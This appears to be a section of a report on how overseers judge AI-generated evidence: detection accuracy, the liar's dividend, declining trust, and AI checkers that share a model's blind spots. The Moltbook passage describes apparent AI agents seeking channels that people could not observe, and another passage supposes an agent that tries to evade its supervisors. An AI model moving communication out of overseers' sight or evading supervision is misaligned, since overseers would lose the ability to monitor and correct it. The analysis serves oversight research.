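Evaluators who know which of their judgments are unreliable can pass those items to someone else. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study knew this to some extent. They were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence 2 out of 7, and 82% of the time when they rated it 7.

Participants were more often right when they were more confident, but they were far too confident overall, although Tan and colleagues call their confidence well calibrated. In the paper, a rating of 1 stands for a 50% chance of being right and a rating of 7 for certainty, so the average rating of 5.18 amounts to expecting about 85% correct. The participants got 65%. An insurer that let any completely confident reviewer decide alone would get nearly one in five of those decisions wrong.

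The models' confidence ratings were misleading if taken at face value. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5, but 29% of the time when it gave a 7. This is partly because six out of seven pictures in the test were fake, and the models tended to give high confidence ratings when they labelled fakes as real.

Kim and Kim found that people who were more confident in their ability to spot AI portraits were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 among phone users and 0.27 among computer users. Participants rated themselves only once, after the task, so such ratings may help an organisation choose reviewers but not decide which of a reviewer's verdicts to doubt. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues reported that students were more confident about real faces than generated ones, but they calculated confidence from how close each rating was to the correct answer. A student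 who was certain that a fake was real therefore received the lowest possible confidence score, so the measure cannot detect overconfidence.

People express less confidence when pollsters ask about their abilities in general. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, reported in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), 3% said they find it very easy to tell whether an online video is genuine.

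### Asking a crowd

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people post pictures and videos, and others argue about whether AI made them. Some posters already know the answer and want to test the community. They privately tell a bot the answer, and after 12 hours the bot sums up the community's opinion as a score and reveals the truth. Elmas analysed 285 of these posts from May 2025 to April 2026.

The community classified 72.3% of the 285 items correctly. It recognised 95 of the 119 AI items but mislabelled 55 of the 166 real ones as AI, which gives a d′ of 1.27 and a c of −0.20, a bias towards answering "AI". It did better than Tan and colleagues' judges, but the comparison is loose. Posters chose items that would make good puzzles, only their word supports the correct answers, and most of the test posts could not be scored because they lacked an answer or enough comments.

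The people who explained their verdicts were individually right 66% of the time. When three of them commented on a post, the majority was right 45% of the time (20 posts), compared with 85% when four or more commented (27 posts). With so few posts, these figures could easily be due to chance. But in nine of the 11 mistakes made by groups of three, the majority called a real item AI, as one would expect if people shared a suspicion.

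That suspicion grew over the year, with the odds that the community would call a real item AI rising by about 16% a month. The community also seemed to get better at recognising AI items, and its overall accuracy did not change detectably. A falling c with a constant d′ produces this pattern. Elmas attributes it to people adjusting as generated content becomes more common, which is plausible, though he had no separate measure of how common it was.

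A crowd can also help without averaging its members' judgments, because one member may find out where the picture came from. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons mentioned checking the source, such as by a reverse image search, while 70.5% mentioned something visible in the item. Yet 20.6% of the bot's summaries of the discussions included evidence about the source. The 3.9% and 20.6% figures are not strictly comparable, because most of the summaries covered posts whose authors did not know the answer, and the forum forbids giving away the answer to a test post. Elmas's interpretation that one good source can decide a whole thread is still plausible.

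### How many fakes there are

An evaluator cannot work out from these accuracy figures alone how likely an accepted item is to be genuine. That also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are genuine, and reliable figures for it are scarce. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI-generated content are well documented, but systematic data on how often they occur remain limited.

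In October 2026, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* reported that AI-generated false content had reached nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Fact-checkers select items that are spreading and look doubtful, so this figure doesn't measure how common such content is overall. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform carries 100,000 posts, of which 500 are AI-generated falsehoods and 4,500 are other falsehoods. If fact-checkers examine 25 of the AI-generated falsehoods and 75 of the others, a quarter of their checks concern AI-generated content, though it accounts for 10% of the platform's falsehoods and 0.5% of its posts.

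A rise in the share is just as ambiguous. Forgers may be making more fakes, other kinds of falsehood may be declining, or editors may have become more interested in AI. The figure does show that AI fakes are now a routine part of fact-checkers' work. It is more relevant to an evaluator who handles disputed viral items than to one who reads ordinary customer complaints. More than three quarters of Full Fact's checks concern something other than AI fakes, so a reviewer who learned only to spot AI would be unprepared for most of them.

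Surveys of the public are a worse source for how much AI-generated content people see. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told Cooke (2026) that millions of people say they now encounter AI-generated political content, but such reports can't be trusted if people can't reliably recognise it. Someone with the same error rate as Tan and colleagues' participants would report 36 fakes after looking at 100 genuine photographs.

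### When the evaluator has more than the picture

One objection to all these experiments is that they remove the context people normally use to judge whether something is real. Outside the laboratory, a photograph comes with a sender, a date and a story, and other people may have seen the same event. Courts rely on case files, testimony and records of who handled the evidence, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge their test left out. A judge's mediocre ability to spot generated images by eye matters less if the judge can question the photographer.

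The experiments also make the task easier by telling people to look for fakes. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that withheld this warning at first. Researchers asked 17 radiologists to rate the technical quality of X-rays generated by ChatGPT, then asked whether anything seemed unusual. Only seven mentioned AI. Once told that the set contained fakes, the radiologists averaged 75% accuracy, and those with long careers did no better than beginners. In AI oversight, most evaluators are in the same position as the radiologists before the warning. They are assessing a system's conduct or the quality of an answer and are not thinking about authenticity.

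A broader objection is that the alarm over AI misinformation is overdone. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that misinformation was already cheap to produce and plentiful, and that its spread is limited by how many people want it, so more of it, or more realistic versions, should make little difference. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, covers 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. It rates 66 as having little or no potential for specific harmful consequences, which gives the objection some support, and the other 46 as having substantial potential. The items are a selection of examples, so neither number is a good guide to AI misinformation in general.

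The argument from demand works well for audiences who choose what to read, but less well for evaluators, who have to assess what others send them. A claims handler receives pictures of rotten fruit because the sender wants a refund. Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers sending shops AI-altered photographs of spoiled or damaged goods, and of platforms that could not tell whether AI was involved. In this setting, fakes are limited by how many people stand to gain from sending one and by how much effort it takes, and AI generation reduces that effort.

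Evaluators have very different amounts of context depending on their job. A regulator investigating a single accident can ask for the original file, interview witnesses, and compare the footage with the system's own logs, and so would probably do better than the laboratory figures suggest. A paid rater who compares two answers about a news photograph, or a clerk who sorts hundreds of incident reports a day, works in conditions much closer to those of Tan and colleagues' test, usually without the test's warning that some items are fake.

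People who can check a source also don't always do so. Anyone on r/RealOrAI could run an image search, but few mentioned one. Checks add to reviewers' workload, and Naito's inequality implies that reviewers will skip some of them when the queue is long. A sender who can generate a photograph can also generate the accompanying letter, so the context needs authenticating too. Reserving the slower checks for items that reviewers feel unsure about would miss the fakes that they confidently accept.

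## The liar's dividend: denying authentic evidence

Most people now know that recordings can be convincingly forged. Someone incriminated by a genuine recording can therefore call it fake, and some of the audience may believe them. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this benefit the liar's dividend. They also described liars forging evidence to contradict an accusation, which is riskier than simply denying the recording is real because an expert may expose the forgery.

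In 2017 an American mayor, Jim Fouts, dismissed recordings of him making derogatory comments about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites his case as a model for the first experiments on whether such denials benefit the people who make them.

### What counts as a liar's dividend

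People disbelieve authentic evidence for other reasons too. Some are sceptical in general and tend to judge everything fake, even when nobody encourages them to. Partisan disbelief depends on whom the evidence hurts, as when a voter rejects a video of her own candidate but would have accepted a similar one of an opponent. Other people make honest mistakes. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped to spur a failed coup. If the video was real and the accusers believed their claim, they were honestly mistaken.

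A liar's dividend requires someone who knows the evidence is authentic, claims it is fake, and benefits from the claim. Overseers have a practical reason to distinguish this from honest doubt, because a penalty for false statements may deter a liar but will not persuade someone who sincerely doubts the evidence.

The tactic works only if the audience knows that convincing fakes exist, a condition that is now easy to meet. Schiff and colleagues found that 22% of their respondents in February 2021 had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 8% in November 2022, though they recruited the two groups through different platforms. In October 2026, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported forensics expert Hany Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. Whether or not the estimate is right, viewers who hear it will find a denial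 more plausible.

The tactic also requires that denial be easy and that the audience be unable to determine whether the evidence is genuine. Anyone can call a video fake in one sentence, but proving it genuine may take a forensic laboratory. The detection experiments show that ordinary viewers cannot tell by eye. A judge who can question witnesses often can determine whether a video is genuine, so the tactic should work less well in court than on social media.

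### How much doubt a denial should add

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability, equal to one minus the credibility that a genuine recording has for a reasonable audience. In the earlier example of the delivery robot, a video of an injury left the regulator 87% sure when fakes were rare and 40% sure when they were common. By this measure, the company's dividend rises from 13% to 60% before the company has denied anything.

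The denial should then change a regulator's view very little. Suppose that 90% of companies whose robot had injured someone would deny it, and that every innocent company would. A regulator who thought the company was 40% likely to be guilty should lower that to 37.5% after the denial, because guilty companies deny almost as often as innocent ones. If a denial moves people much further than that, either they had not considered forgery before the denial, or something other than the evidence has moved them.

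### Four old scandals and 15,287 Americans

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. Each respondent read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive. The researchers then added a response they had written. In four of the experiments, they compared silence with a false claim that the report was misinformation. One version of the claim appealed to informational uncertainty, the idea that it is hard to know what is true. The other, which they call oppositional rallying, blamed the politician's opponents and so invited supporters to unite behind the politician.

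Respondents then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Two of the experiments shared a design and compared text with video. The table shows how much each claim raised support relative to silence, in standard deviations.

| Claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | not significant | not significant |
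| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | not significant | 0.14 |

Across all four experiments, the average effect for text was 0.17 for uncertainty and 0.21 for rallying. An effect of 0.2 means that, about 56% of the time, a randomly chosen respondent who saw the claim would be more supportive than a randomly chosen respondent who did not. Even this modest change in individual support is useful to a politician. In the 2021 experiment, the share of respondents who refused to support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Rallying also increased support among the opposing party, with an effect of 0.17, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own party.

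A regulator needs to establish what a company's system did, whether or not she supports the company, so the results on belief are more relevant to oversight than those on support. The last experiment asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. When the politician stayed silent, 44% of participants believed it, compared with 36% and 35% after the two claims. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no clear change in belief. Because all the scandals were genuine, these results also can't show whether the claims made people worse at telling real scandals from fake ones or just more suspicious in general.

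The weak results for video are reassuring, but less certain than they appear in the table. For the 2022 experiment, *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* also reports estimates that exclude the question about donations. In these, the effect of the uncertainty claim on video is 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so a small dividend is quite possible. When the researchers combined the two claims, as originally planned, the effect on video was 0.11 and statistically significant. The comparison between media is also slightly unfair, because politicians called the written reports false but called the videos deepfakes, a more specific accusation that is perhaps harder to believe.

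Politicians' claims that stories were fake did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Only 23% to 33% of respondents in the groups where the politician stayed silent trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall, and each respondent saw at most a couple of denials. A politician who calls stories fake every week might have a different effect.

### Is there anything new about it?

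Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues therefore used one text-only experiment with 2,996 respondents to compare the uncertainty claim with a plain denial and an apology. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations and the plain denial by 0.06, but the second difference could easily be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that liars today may do no better than liars in the past, although the state of the media may now make plain denials more effective too.

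Chesney and Citron predicted that denials would work, and that the dividend would grow as more people learned how dangerous deepfakes can be. The second prediction still needs a direct test, which would teach some people about deepfakes, leave others untaught, and then show both groups a denial. The existing data contain only hints, and they point in different directions. In the 2021 experiment, the claims seemed to work slightly better on people with more media literacy, but the difference was not significant. Among supporters of the opposing party, rallying worked better on people who knew less about deepfakes. Organisations that train evaluators should still take the prediction seriously, since a course that only warns people about fakes could make them more likely to believe a false denial.

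A fact-check can remove the benefit. In another of the experiments, some respondents read the uncertainty claim followed by a statement, attributed to a non-partisan organisation, that the politician had made the comments as originally reported. The claim alone raised support by 0.08, while the claim and fact-check together had an effect of −0.01. The 0.08 was itself barely distinguishable from zero, so the fact-check had little to undo. But politicians whose lie had just been exposed still had about as much support as those who had said nothing.

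### A larger dividend for video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was so well protected against false denials. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring their words, and told them the politician had been accused of being drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

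On a seven-point scale, participants rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. They rated Comey's at 4.07 and 3.01. The average gap was 1.22 points, or about one standard deviation. Participants were also 0.94 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to think the video was manipulated after the deepfake claim.

Much of the disagreement with Schiff and colleagues probably comes from using an apology as the comparison. A politician who apologises confirms the allegation, so the gap combines the benefit of the deepfake claim with the damage done by the confession, and the two can't be separated without a group in which the politician stays silent. The ratings of the video have the same problem. Hardly anyone apologises for a fake video, so the apology may have lowered suspicion as much as the deepfake claim raised it. Grohmann and colleagues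 defend their choice by arguing that, before deepfakes, a politician caught on video could not realistically deny it. That makes the apology a fair baseline for the past, but comparing against it does not isolate the effect of lying.

The apology can't be the whole explanation, though. Schiff and colleagues also compared a claim of misinformation with an apology, for scandals reported in text, and found a gap only a tenth as large. The type of scandal may explain some of the difference. Apologising for an insult shows some decency, whereas admitting to being drunk at work confirms the incompetence that the leadership scale measured. The footage was also ambiguous, because people slur their words for reasons other than drink. Finally, the German participants did not know the politicians, while about half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to respondents, which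 may have made them harder to deny.

The sample is small, but the margin of error on the 1.22 gap is about 0.35, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The makeup of the sample is a bigger concern, because about 63% of participants were students, the average age was 30, and none could vote for either politician.

Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that about a sixth of the gap, 0.20 of the 1.22 points, arose because people came to believe that the video was fake. The estimate is rough because the experiment did not control that belief directly, but it suggests that most of the advantage had other sources, such as not having confessed. The 0.94-point change in suspicion is therefore more relevant than the larger change in leadership ratings to an evaluator who cares only about what happened. After the deepfake claim, participants rated Comey's video 4.12, where 4 meant "undecided", and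 an undecided regulator may be enough for a company that wants to avoid a finding against it.

Some people disbelieve authentic evidence even when no one has denied it. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. This partisan disbelief helps liars, because a denial gives supporters a respectable reason for a conclusion they already wanted to reach. An engineer who reviews a complaint about her own company's model could be in a similar position, although the experiment did not involve anyone like her.

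### Tesla and the recordings of Elon Musk

The best-known attempt to raise such doubts about an automated system came in a lawsuit over Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance technology. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Model X hit a concrete barrier. His family blamed Autopilot and wanted to use recordings of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praising its safety. Tesla refused to rule out that some of the clips were deepfakes, according to *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety* (Nayak and O'Kane, 2023).

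Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's argument "deeply troubling". She wrote that it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". She ordered Musk to testify under oath for up to three hours, by video link, about whether he was the person in the recordings. At the hearing, Tesla's lawyer said that the company had not meant to suggest that the videos were fake, and that it had raised the issue "because we're living in a world today where these things exist".

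That is the appeal to informational uncertainty almost word for word. It is weaker than the lie Chesney and Citron had in mind, because Tesla never said that any recording was false. The case was also poorly suited to the tactic, because the recordings included a TED talk and a test drive with a CBS journalist, which had plenty of witnesses, and Musk himself was available to answer questions. Gizmodo pointed out that one disputed recording, from 2016, had been on YouTube since before the word "deepfake" appeared online.

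Tesla lost the argument, but the judge declined to penalise the company for its handling of the family's requests. The family's lawyer had told the judge that the dispute over Musk's statements had been "very consuming". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which discusses commanders and states facing the International Criminal Court, argues more generally that a claim of fakery can help a party procedurally even if it never persuades the judges.

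The recordings also documented Musk's statements about Autopilot rather than its performance. Evidence about the crash came largely from other sources, including Tesla's account of how often the car had failed to detect Huang's hands on the wheel.

### Moltbook and faked evidence of AI behaviour

Evidence of what AI systems do can be fake, and false alarms make later denials easier to believe. On 28 January 2026, Moltbook opened as a forum for AI agents, where humans were supposedly only allowed to watch. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion, writing manifestos against humanity and asking for channels that people could not observe. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

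Much of this came from people. One researcher traced three of the most viral screenshots about private communication. Two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*).

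Li tried to measure the human influence from the timing of posts. Agents on Moltbook typically woke up every few hours to check the site, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will disrupt that pattern. For each author, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length, and classified authors with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li found no viral theme that had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

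The method is clever but hard to verify. Li's main check uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. In one account, human-run agents did, because their operators were paying attention. In the other, automatic agents resumed before people did, which raised the autonomous share from 9.2% to 47.9% in the days after the restart. Posting times can also mislead, because an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons and a person can write a manifesto and schedule it.

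Other researchers read the same forum differently. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents "spontaneously develop governance, economies, tribal identities, and organized religion" within three to five days, though it also found most of the interaction shallow. An overseer could not have told from the posts whether AI agents were really organising against people. She would have needed the instructions each operator had given, which were on the operators' own machines.

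The people who called the Moltbook posts fake were largely right, so the episode is not an example of the liar's dividend. But it does make authentic evidence easier to deny. A company whose agent really does try to evade its supervisors can now mention Moltbook and suggest that a person typed the words. Some doubt about future screenshots is sensible, but it should not extend to a developer's own disclosures, such as Anthropic's account of the false tip in Philadelphia, because a company has little reason to forge evidence against itself.

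### Who gains, and what limits them

Developers facing a lawsuit or an investigation have the most obvious motive to deny authentic evidence. Businesses that deploy a system, such as a hospital whose scheduling agent has turned patients away, also have a motive, as do users who set an agent to do something illegal. They can claim that the evidence is synthetic, or that someone else wrote the agent's prompt. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) compares the liar's dividend to older defences in computer crime, in which the accused blames malicious software or "some other dude".

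Each of these people may succeed just by delaying the evaluator, because checking a disputed item takes much longer than reading an ordinary one. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for an ordinary incident report and four hours for one whose authenticity someone disputes. If companies dispute 5% of the reports, the average time per report rises from 10 minutes to 21.5, and the same staff can handle fewer than half as many. False denials raise L in Naito's inequality, and the queue grows even if every denial eventually fails.

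Logs are a natural alternative to video evidence, since they record what a system did. But they make it harder for a developer to deny what happened only if someone else holds a copy, preferably one made before the dispute began. Outsiders can also accuse the developer of editing the logs. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) warns that wrongdoers can dismiss logs as well as recordings, particularly as AI agents increasingly fetch the footage and compile the timelines that investigators read. It adds that victims may have to sacrifice some privacy by handing over location traces or raw sensor data to prove that their evidence is real. Signed records could make it easier to rule out tampering.

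Evidence from several independent sources is harder to dismiss. In Scottish criminal cases, prosecutors generally can't prove a crucial fact with one witness's testimony unless a second, independent source supports it. The robot example with common fakes shows why this rule makes sense. A second video of equal weight from an unconnected witness would raise the regulator's confidence from 40% to 80%, and a third would raise it to 96%. This is true only if the videos are independent, so an investigator should check where each one came from before counting it as separate evidence.

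Penalties matter because the public seems to punish falsehoods so little, judging by the fact-checked politicians. Testifying under oath makes lying riskier because it is then perjury, and in the Tesla case the company softened its position at the hearing where the judge was considering Musk's testimony. But a court has to know whom to question. On Moltbook, one human account could control hundreds of agents, and 39% of the comments Li collected had no author's name.

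## Declining trust and what evaluators fall back on

Evaluators can check few of their sources themselves, so they have to decide which ones to trust. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition of trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, whether or not one can monitor them. Trustworthiness is a property of the source and depends on its ability, goodwill and integrity. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a source as much as its trustworthiness warrants.

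### When a loss of trust does harm

A fall in trust is a mistake only when trust falls further than reliability has, and that mistake does harm only if it changes a decision.

Suppose a regulator receives 100 complaints about a chatbot. Investigating a false complaint wastes a day, and ignoring a true one does as much harm as wasting four days. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever a complaint has more than a 20% chance of being true. If fabricated complaints cut the share of true ones from 90% to 40%, a regulator who correctly estimates the share at 40% still investigates every complaint and wastes 60 days. A regulator who estimates it at 30% is too suspicious but also investigates them all. One who estimates it at 15% ignores them all, which does as much harm as wasting 160 days.

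According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, people presume that others are honest, often without considering the alternative. They start to doubt when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that conflicts with known facts, or a warning from a third party. This presumption works well as long as most messages are honest. It would also explain why most of the radiologists who saw generated X-rays did not mention AI until the researchers told them about the fakes, though Levine's theory is mainly about people talking to one another.

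Levine and his colleagues found that people usually uncover lies afterwards, through other witnesses, physical evidence or a confession, and rarely from the liar's manner. An evaluator who becomes suspicious therefore needs other evidence to check.

### What the polls found

In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media's reporting. The figure was 53% in 1997 and 28% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* Most of this decline happened before deepfakes existed.

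Trust then rose 5 points to 33% in September 2026. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to Republicans. Their trust rose from 8% to 22% in a year, while Democrats' trust slipped from 51% to 50% (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). The 2025 poll reached 1,000 adults by telephone and had a margin of error of 4 points (Mediaite, *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low*). If the 2026 poll was similar, the margin of error on the change is nearly 6 points, so the overall rise could be due to chance. The 14-point rise among Republicans is too large to be explained by chance.

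American news almost certainly did not become nearly three times as reliable in a year, so most of the change among Republicans must have another cause. In a poll for Medill Local News Initiative's *Alliance for Trust/Medill Trust Tracker* (2026), 77% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats said that most journalists try to manipulate the news for political or commercial purposes. Both groups were judging the same profession, so at least one of them must be badly misjudging it.

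The wording of the question matters too. *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds* (Bannister, 2026) reports that television news and newspapers scored historic lows in June 2026, when Gallup asked how much confidence people had in various institutions. Three months later, Gallup's question about trust in reporting led to headlines about a recovery.

The United States is also unusual. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which surveyed about 2,000 people in each of 48 countries and territories, found that 40% trusted most news most of the time. That figure had not changed for three years, although image and video generators improved greatly over that period. If synthetic media were destroying trust in news everywhere, the figure should have fallen.

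Most Americans have little trust in those who build and regulate AI, either. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. A regulator who publishes a reassuring finding about a company's model therefore has to overcome public distrust of both the regulator and the company.

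### What people say and what they do

A survey answer about trust is a poor guide to how someone will treat a particular document. Song and colleagues cite research suggesting that some Americans claim to distrust journalism to seem savvy. They also cite a warning from other researchers that it is increasingly unclear what people have in mind when pollsters ask about "news media" in general. A respondent may be thinking of a television host she dislikes and still believe the local paper's report of a road accident.

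Sacha Altay, Benjamin Lyons and Ariana Modirrousta-Galian asked Americans to rate the accuracy of headlines, and varied the share of false ones from 17% to 83% (*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, 2024). People who saw more false headlines said they trusted the news less, but they did not rate individual headlines as less accurate. This suggests that their response criterion, c in signal detection theory, did not change.

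That is mildly good news for oversight, because evaluators judge individual items, and their general opinion of the media may not affect those judgements much. It is also worrying, because the participants didn't become more suspicious even when five in six headlines were false and they had good reason to. An evaluator whose queue fills with fabricated reports might complain about the queue but still approve the reports.

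### Do deepfakes cause distrust?

The best-known experiment on this is *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick. They showed 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions of a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Two were short clips with no explanation. The third was the full video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele supplies the voice. Afterwards, participants said whether they thought Obama had ever made the insult.

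The unexplained clips left more people unsure than the full video did (about 36%, compared with 27.5%), but they did not deceive significantly more people. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes create uncertainty, which reduces trust.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The experiment randomized which video people watched but not who felt unsure, so people who already distrusted social media may have been more likely to answer "don't know". It also had no comparison group that watched an ordinary video or no video, so the difference may reflect how much the explanation reassured people rather than how much the deepfake disturbed them. The experiment measured trust in news on social media, where some extra doubt is probably healthy.

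Altay and colleagues' result supports the second half, since they controlled how much false news people saw and trust fell. But they used written headlines, and the exposure was concentrated. The false denials that Schiff and colleagues tested did not lower trust in the media. Exposure to fabrications can evidently reduce trust, but there is little evidence that it explains much of the long decline.

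### Suspecting AI authorship

Suspicion can lower an evaluator's opinion of a text even when nothing is wrong with it. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their written profiles. Participants trusted the hosts about equally whether they believed that people had written all the profiles or that AI had. When participants believed the profiles were a mixture, they placed less trust in hosts whose profiles they suspected were AI-written. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect.

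Most channels that evaluators use now mix human and AI-generated material. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, used an AI model to score 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of AI authorship. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, though this is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening came second, with 5.7%.

Some of these accusations rested on evidence. Several reviewers of the same book independently pointed out pasted chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Dibia could not establish who had written the books, so he can't say how often the reviewers were right. The distinction is still useful to anyone who handles complaints, because an untraceable sender is a better reason for doubt than a dull style. A report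 from a user whose English is stiff and repetitive may look machine-made and still describe a real injury.

Song and colleagues measured trust in false stories among readers who had no reason to think about authorship. In June 2023, they gave 1,601 people in Spain and Britain three short false stories each: that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that Britain had changed its citizen registry to match a dictionary's new definition of "woman", and that a COVID-19 vaccine had created a new blood type. People had written half the versions and ChatGPT the other half. Authorship had no significant effect on trust overall, though it did matter in some combinations of topic and slant. Trust varied with the topic, the article's slant, and the reader's age, gender and political ideology.

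All the stories were false, so the experiment can't show whether any of these readers were good at telling true stories from false ones. But readers' trust depended on their politics and generally not on whether a machine wrote the story, which suggests that the Replicant Effect comes from suspicion of machine authorship rather than from the writing itself.

### Prior beliefs and group loyalty

An evaluator who doubts the evidence still has to reach a conclusion, so she relies more on what she already believed. This happens even if she reasons without bias. In the delivery robot example, suppose one regulator starts out 10% sure that the robot injured someone and another starts at 50%. When fakes are rare, the video raises their estimates to 87% and 98%, so they nearly agree. When fakes are common, it raises them to only 40% and 86%. The first regulator will then probably close the case while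 the second opens an investigation, though both reasoned correctly from the same video.

People also judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Song and colleagues cite studies in which people, especially the politically engaged, classed information that fitted their ideology as reliable whether or not it was true. They also describe research on news outlets that readers regard as hostile, where favourable changes to the content did little for readers' trust in it, while unfavourable ones reinforced their distrust. A company or agency that has lost people's trust therefore cannot easily regain it by improving.

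These findings concern politics, and researchers have not measured how far they apply to professional evaluators. Party loyalty probably doesn't affect how an auditor judges a chatbot, but she may well have views about the company that made it or about whether AI is dangerous. The weaker her evidence, the more those views will determine her conclusion.

### Asking a chatbot

People can also ask an AI system. This may appeal most to those who no longer trust human sources, since a study cited by Song and colleagues found that people who distrust others are more inclined to trust content that machines generate or moderate. In the *Digital News Report 2025*, 9% of respondents said they would use an AI chatbot to check something they suspected was false, compared with 38% who would turn to a news source they trusted.

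Users of the social network X can tag an AI assistant in a reply and ask it whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found that users made about 1.67 million such requests in English to two assistants, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These requests were 7.6% of all exchanges with the two assistants.

When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one called it true and the other false. On 100 posts that professional fact-checkers had also rated, Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The professionals agreed with one another only 64% of the time, and versions of Grok queried directly, instead of through X, agreed with the professionals about that often. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of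 the posts.

In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, the assistants' verdicts made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently.

In a 2025 study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters examined about 3,000 answers to news questions from four popular AI assistants. They found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. Assistants have improved since, so today's error rates are probably lower. Still, an evaluator who turns to a chatbot because she no longer knows which sources to believe needs it to handle sources well.

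### When the checker resembles the system

Evaluators who use one AI model to check another also face the risk that both may have the same faults. Two models trained on the same web pages may repeat the same falsehood, and if both search the web for confirmation, they may find the same fabricated article.

Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that an answer is right, and she has a second model check it. The second model approves 95% of right answers. If it approves only 20% of wrong ones, its approval raises her confidence to about 98%. If it shares the first model's blind spots and approves 90% of wrong ones, her confidence rises only to 90.5%. She can't tell these cases apart from the approval alone. She would have to test the second model on answers she knows are wrong, preferably ones the first model produced.

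The overlap can be large even between models from different developers, as it was for the four AI models that judged Tan and colleagues' photographs. Using another company's model therefore helps, but less than it appears to.

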